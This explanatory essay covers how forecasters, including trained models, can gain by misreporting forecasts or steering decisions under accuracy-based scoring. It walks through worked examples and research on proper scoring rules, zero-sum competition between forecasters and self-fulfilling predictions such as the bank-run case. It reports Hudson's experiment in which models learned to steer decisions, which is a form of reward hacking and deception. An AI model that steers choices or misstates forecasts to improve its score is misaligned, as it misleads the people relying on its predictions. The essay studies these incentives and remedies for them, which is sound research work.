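A forecaster that aims only for accuracy can improve its score by steering a single decision, while a recommender can improve its score by changing its users over many visits. Suppose a decision-maker must choose between action A, which succeeds with probability 0.6, and action B, which succeeds with probability 0.1. The forecaster, which may be a person or a trained model, knows both probabilities and announces a forecast for each action. The decision-maker takes the action with the higher forecast, sees whether it succeeds, and penalises the forecaster by the squared error of its forecast for that action. Nobody finds out whether the other action would have succeeded.

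| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Action taken | Expected squared error | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (honest) | 0.1 (honest) | A | 0.24 | 60% |
| 0.05 | 0.1 (honest) | B | 0.09 | 10% |

The forecaster receives no penalty for its false forecast about A because the decision-maker never tries A. Its forecast for B is correct, so its track record would look excellent.

If an action succeeds with probability p and the forecast is q, the expected squared error is

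(p − q)² + p(1 − p).

The first part measures how wrong the forecast is, and the second measures how unpredictable the action's outcome is. Normally a forecaster can reduce only the first part. Here the forecaster also influences which action's p goes into the formula, so it can reduce the second part by steering the choice toward B, which is easier to predict because it nearly always fails.

A different scoring rule wouldn't solve this. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes a 2010 proof by Othman and Sandholm that if the decision-maker always takes the action with the best forecast, no symmetric scoring rule can guarantee that a single forecaster will report honestly on the best action. Symmetric rules treat all outcomes alike, so they contain no information about which ones the decision-maker wants.

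Forecasters may also steer towards the action they think earlier forecasts were most wrong about, rather than the most predictable one. In a *decision market*, which Hanson proposed in 1999, traders revise a public forecast for each action and earn money for improving on the previous one. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market forecasts a 2/3 chance of profit for solar and a 2/5 chance for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If the trader reports these beliefs honestly, the company chooses wind, and the trader earns nothing because the wind forecast was already right. If the trader reports 1/3 for solar but claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and the trader expects to earn 2/9 of a point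 for correcting the solar forecast.

### Paying for success

Suppose the decision-maker instead rewards the forecaster with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The forecaster now expects a reward of 0.6 if the decision-maker takes A and 0.1 if it takes B, so it does best by recommending A. But once the decision-maker takes A, the expected reward is the same whether the forecaster put A's chance of success at 0.6 or 0.99. The forecast affects the reward only by determining which action is taken, like the confidence of the classifier trained to advise a person.

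Adding a small accuracy score corrects this:

pay = success − ε · (squared error on the action taken).

If the decision-maker takes A, the expected pay is 0.6 − ε[0.24 + (q − 0.6)²], which is highest at q = 0.6 for any positive ε. If it takes B, the expected pay is at most 0.1 − 0.09ε. Honesty about A is therefore best as long as

0.6 − 0.24ε > 0.1 − 0.09ε, or ε < 0.5/0.15 ≈ 3.3.

With ε = 1, an honest forecaster scores 0.36 and one that steers to B scores 0.01. With ε = 5, accuracy is weighted so heavily that steering to B scores higher again.

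The forecaster gets the same reward whether it forecasts 0, 0.1 or 0.55 for B, because the forecast for B only has to stay below the one for A. If A becomes unavailable, the decision-maker therefore has no reason to trust the forecast for B.

*Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, works out which payment schemes of this kind never penalise honesty. An expert recommends an action and predicts the result, and the decision-maker follows the recommendation. The schemes that qualify all amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the project, which pay out in proportion to the decision-maker's utility, so an expert who owns shares wants the project to go well. If the price rises with the number of shares, the expert buys until the next share costs more than they expect it to pay, which reveals how much utility they expect. The expert must never hold a negative number of shares,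 because they would then profit if the project failed.

The pay in the two-action example has this form. Let y be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Then y² = y, so

y − ε(y − q)² = (1 − ε + 2εq)·y − εq².

A forecaster who announces q buys 1 − ε + 2εq shares for a total price of εq². If ε is at most 1, the number of shares is never negative, so the scheme works whatever the true probabilities are. With ε = 3, a forecast of 0.1 gives the forecaster −1.4 shares. Honesty still has the higher expected payoff in the original example, because A is much more likely to succeed than B. But if A's chance of success were 0.3, the forecaster's expected payoff would be −0.33 for honesty and −0.17 for steering the decision to B.

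Oesterheld and Conitzer also prove that a scheme that is safe for all possible beliefs can't strictly reward the forecaster for getting anything right about the recommended action's outcome except its expected utility. With only success and failure, expected utility is the same as the probability of success, so this excludes nothing. With three outcomes, it does. Suppose a risky action is worth 0 or 1 with equal probability, while a safe one is always worth 0.45. The risky action is better by 0.05 on average. If the decision-maker rewards the forecaster with the outcome's value minus ε times the sum of the squared errors on the three probabilities, an honest forecast loses 0.5ε for the risky action and nothing for the safe one. The forecaster then prefers the safe action once ε exceeds 0.1. If the two actions were closer in value, a smaller ε would be enough.

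Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, get round this limit by assuming a minimum gap between actions. Suppose utility lies between 0 and 1, and the expected utilities of any two actions differ by more than Δ. The decision-maker can then pay

utility + Δ · (a strictly proper score between 0 and 1).

This leads the forecaster to the best action and makes an honest forecast of its outcome the only optimal one. In the two-action example the gap is 0.5, so the theorem guarantees honesty for any weight below 0.5. Direct calculation gives a higher limit of 3.3, because the honest squared errors for A and B differ by only 0.15, while the theorem covers differences of up to 1. Boeken and colleagues suggest that a decision-maker may know of such a gap when one action is high-risk and high-reward, such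 as a dangerous operation. When many actions are similar, the gap may be so small that the accuracy score gets almost no weight.

### Removing the reward for predictability

Chen and colleagues keep the accuracy score and change how the decision-maker chooses. They prove that a decision market can strictly reward honesty about every action only if every action has some chance of being taken. Otherwise a trader's expected score can't depend on what the trader believes about an action nobody will try. The decision-maker therefore chooses at random, giving every action some chance, and divides each score by the chance of taking that action, so scores for unlikely actions get more weight.

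Suppose the decision-maker takes the action with the higher forecast 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time. For an honest forecaster, the expected penalty is

0.95 · (0.24/0.95) + 0.05 · (0.09/0.05) = 0.33.

Steering the decision to B would swap the two chances, but the division would still cancel them. Reporting 0.05 for A therefore gains the forecaster nothing and adds (0.6 − 0.05)² ≈ 0.30 to the penalty.

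The drawback is that the decision-maker has to take B in one case out of 20, which lowers the success rate from 60% to 57.5%. If B were a catastrophic action, few people would agree to this. Lowering the chance to 1 in 1,000 reduces the harm, but the decision-maker then has to multiply B's score by 1,000. Hudson points out that training a model with very small probabilities requires a very large amount of data.

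Boeken and colleagues suggest estimating the unpredictability and subtracting it. If the decision-maker takes an action n times under the same forecast q, and a share p̂ of the attempts succeed, the penalty is

(p̂ − q)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1).

On average this equals (p − q)² exactly, even with only two attempts. An honest forecaster therefore has an expected penalty of zero for both A and B. But a forecaster who gives 0.05 for A and the correct 0.1 for B also has an expected penalty of zero. The method removes the reward for steering, but it doesn't make honesty about A strictly better.

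Hudson's solution is to have two or more forecasters compete. Each one's penalty is its own squared error minus the average of the others'. With two forecasters, the first one's expected penalty is

(p − q₁)² − (p − q₂)²,

because the action's unpredictability affects both equally and cancels out. Suppose both know the true probabilities, and the decision-maker believes the more favourable forecast for each action. If only one calls A 0.05, the decision-maker believes the other and still takes A, and the first forecaster loses about 0.30. If both call A 0.05, the decision-maker takes B and neither gains, but either one could then earn 0.30 by being honest about A. Exaggerating doesn't pay either, since a forecast of 0.9 for B would lead to B and cost 0.64.

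Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the best action and all forecasters report honestly on it. The decision-maker doesn't have to tell the forecasters what counts as a good outcome. Hudson also proves that any symmetric scheme with these properties must be zero-sum, meaning that a forecaster can gain only what the others lose. An ordinary accuracy loss is not zero-sum, so developers are unlikely to get this kind of honesty by accident.

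The proofs assume that all forecasters have the same information. Without that assumption, a forecaster can gain by misreporting. Suppose the decision-maker averages the two forecasts, which Hudson proves also works for two equally informed forecasters. Both forecasters know that A's chance is 0.6. Forecaster 1 knows that B's chance is 0.1, but forecaster 2 believes it is 0.4. If both report honestly, the decision-maker takes A, and neither gains. If forecaster 1 instead reports 0 for A and 0.21 for B, the averages are 0.3 for A and 0.305 for B. The decision-maker then takes B, and forecaster 1 gains 0.09 − 0.012 ≈ 0.08 because its forecast for B is closer to the truth than its rival's. Like the trader in the energy market, it steers the decision towards the action it knows more about than others do.

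Hudson tested the idea in a small artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training passed a gradient through each forecast's effect on the decision, so it directly rewarded models for steering the decision. Models trained on accuracy alone became the most accurate on the actions taken. But their accuracy across all actions rose early and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's utility stopped improving. With zero-sum training, both kinds of accuracy rose and utility kept rising.

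Zero-sum training also reduced steering in models that had already learned it. The version that worked best compared two predictions from the same model, made by randomly switching off different parts of the network. It reduced steering faster and further than removing the gradient through the decision. Training worked even though the two predictions differed somewhat, as they might if two forecasters had different information. But both predictions came from a single network, so this is weak evidence that the method would work for forecasters who know different things.

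### When no forecast can be correct

In the two-action example, honest forecasts exist because A's and B's chances don't depend on what the forecaster says, but in other cases the forecast changes the outcome. Boeken and colleagues describe a simplified epidemic in which the government imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many infections is above 50%. Distancing always prevents the infections, and without it they always occur. Every possible forecast is wrong, because a forecast above 50% leads to few infections and a forecast of 50% or less leads to many. A model that retrains on the latest outcome each time alternates forever between forecasting many infections and forecasting few.

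A *conditional forecast* solves this by giving a separate prediction for each decision, such as many infections without distancing and few with it. Both predictions stay correct whatever the government does. Boeken and colleagues prove that if all anyone knows is which variables affect which others, a correct conditional forecast is certain to exist only if its conditions cover every route by which the forecast can affect the outcome. For example, if the forecast also frightens people into staying at home, its conditions have to specify their behaviour as well as the government's.

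In Hudson's smaller example of a missing condition, a professor asks for forecasts of how enjoyable lunch would be at each nearby restaurant but doesn't specify the meal. If the forecaster predicts a disappointing lunch, the professor might order something cheap and then be disappointed. Adding the meal to each condition prevents this but makes the list of actions much longer. Hudson shows that competing forecasters can search such a list by repeatedly halving it, so about 10 comparisons are enough for 1,000 possible lunches.

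Even when correct conditional forecasts exist, an ordinary scoring rule may not reward them. Boeken and colleagues prove that practically no such rule rewards them under every way decisions might depend on forecasts. Suppose one action succeeds half the time and another 10% of the time, and a strange decision-maker takes the second action only if its forecast is exactly 0.2. An honest forecaster gets the first action and an expected squared error of 0.25. A forecaster who says 0.2 for the second action gets that action and an expected squared error of only 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10. Unlike in the earlier two-action example, even the forecast for the action taken is wrong.

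Few real decision-makers behave like this. The theorem means that a scoring rule can't guarantee honesty unless its designer knows something about how forecasts lead to decisions. For example, the schemes that reward success rely on the decision-maker taking whichever action looks best.

### Self-fulfilling forecasts

Some forecasts have several correct values. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability p of a run on a bank. Readers who see a high number withdraw their money, so the true probability becomes

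f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

A forecast p is a *fixed point* if f(p) = p, meaning it is correct once people have reacted to it. The function f has three fixed points, at 10%, 60% and 90%. The expected squared error of any forecast follows from the formula.

| Published probability | True probability after publication | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
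| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The AI gets its best score by announcing that a bank run is certain, which makes a run nearly certain. The correct forecasts of 10% and 90% receive the same score, although the first leaves the bank fairly safe and the second probably ruins it.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about how the world responds, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point unless it lies at an extreme such as 0% or 100%. The error is at most proportional to the forecast's influence, so a forecaster with little influence has little reason to be dishonest. For yes-or-no questions, a designer who knows a limit on the influence can choose a scoring rule that makes the error as small as desired, but this is impossible for questions with three or more outcomes. In their simulations, errors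 larger than 5 to 10% were common.

Repeated retraining avoids the incentive to exaggerate, because each round treats the latest data as fixed when fitting the new model. In 2020, Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt proved that retraining settles on a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved like a bowl everywhere) and the data respond weakly enough to the model. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. A stable model fits the data it produces, but a different model might have a lower loss on the data it would produce if used instead.

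Retraining can reach different stable forecasts depending on where it starts. If the newspaper first publishes 50%, the true probability is 47.6%. Publishing 47.6% lowers the probability further, and the forecasts settle at 10%. If the newspaper first publishes 70%, the true probability is 71.8%, and the forecasts climb to 90%, even though no step in this process rewards the AI for causing a bank run.

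Checking the forecasts against the outcomes would not reveal the problem either. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape events while its predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes, so no efficient test of a given kind can tell them apart. Judging whether the forecasts did any good requires comparing what they caused with what other forecasts would have caused.

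### A stake in the decision

So far the forecaster has cared only about its pay. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, considers experts who also care which decision follows. In his example, a mayor plans to hold a ceremony in the park, or in a banquet hall if rain is likely. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if the mayor rents it.

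Suppose the chance of rain is 0.3, the mayor rents the hall if the forecast is 0.5 or more, and the kickback is worth 0.2 points. Announcing 0.5 instead of 0.3 adds (0.5 − 0.3)² = 0.04 to the forecaster's expected squared error but earns the 0.2-point kickback. Boutilier's remedy is a *compensation rule*, which sets the forecaster's pay so that pay and private benefit together form a proper scoring rule. Here the mayor could deduct 0.2 points whenever the ceremony goes to the hall, which cancels the kickback and leaves the forecaster with an ordinary accuracy score.

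This requires the mayor to know the size of the kickback. If the mayor's figure is slightly wrong, the forecaster might lie, but Boutilier derives limits on the damage. For example, if the mayor underestimates the kickback by 0.01 points, the forecaster gains from exaggerating only when it adds less than 0.01 to the squared error. The forecaster then lies only when the true chance of rain is between 0.4 and 0.5, where the mayor's choice matters least.

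### Predictors with no stake in the outcome

Some researchers want to build predictors that gain nothing from any outcome. Yoshua Bengio, who trained a network on trading profits in the 1990s, is now a leading advocate of this approach. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, another would use those theories to answer questions, and both would track their own uncertainty. In June 2025 Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

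Boeken and colleagues show how ordinary training could produce such a predictor in a simple case. Suppose the conditional forecasts cover every route by which a forecast can affect the outcome, the model family contains the truth, and every action has some chance of being taken. Fitting the model to a large enough record of past outcomes then gives correct forecasts for all actions, and retraining on new data doesn't change them. In the two-action example, the model would learn 0.6 and 0.1 from the record. Training wouldn't reward a forecast of 0.05 for A, because it only compares each forecast with an outcome that has already happened.

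Hudson lists several ways in which a predictor might learn to steer even though no gradient passes through the effects of its forecasts:

- The model might search among possible forecasts internally and choose the one with the best expected score.
- Developers might select models by their results, as in population-based training.
- A model trained only on historical data might behave differently once it can recognise that its forecasts influence events.

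Hudson doesn't estimate how likely these possibilities are, but they mean that a harmless loss function doesn't prove that a predictor has no stake in the outcome. The bank-run example raises a separate objection, since retraining can reach the 90% forecast even if the predictor has no incentive to steer the outcome.

One way to avoid self-fulfilling answers is to ask what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. The newspaper's AI would estimate the chance of a bank run on a day when the paper publishes nothing. This question has a single answer that the forecast can't affect, but once the newspaper publishes the estimate, readers react to it and the chance of a run may change.

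A predictor without goals can also become part of a system that has them. If a program gets the predictor's forecasts for thousands of possible plans and carries out the plan with the best forecast, it tends to choose one whose forecast is too optimistic, as planners that use world models do. The predictor's errors can then determine which plan is carried out, even though the predictor isn't trying to influence the choice.

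### When the measured utility is the wrong one

Rewarding success works only if the decision-maker can measure it. Suppose the decision-maker relies on customers' reports, which are accurate for action A. A third action, C, leads 90% of customers to report success but helps only 20% of them. With ε = 1, an honest forecast for A receives 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36, and one for C receives 0.9 − 0.09 = 0.81. The forecaster therefore recommends C and correctly predicts that 90% of reports will be positive. The accuracy score adds to C's advantage because its reports are easier to predict.

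If the measure is off by at most δ for every action, the action with the highest measured utility is at most 2δ worse than the best action. For C the measure is off by 0.7, so this bound is at least 1.4, which is too loose to be useful.

A decision-maker who can't write a formula for their utility could rate each result afterwards and reward the forecaster according to the rating. The forecaster then benefits from whatever leads to high ratings. Hudson notes that rewarding a forecaster by utility can fail when the outcome changes the decision-maker's preferences or their ability to report them honestly. For example, someone who has come to love gambling videos may rate highly the recommendation that started the habit.

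Competing forecasters avoid part of this problem because their rewards don't depend on anyone's utility. The decision-maker can ask them to predict several results of each action, such as customers' reports next week and their health a year later, and then decide how much each result matters. They would predict good reports but bad health for C. But the decision-maker still has to wait a year and measure customers' health to score the health forecasts, because no scoring rule can score a forecast of something nobody observes.
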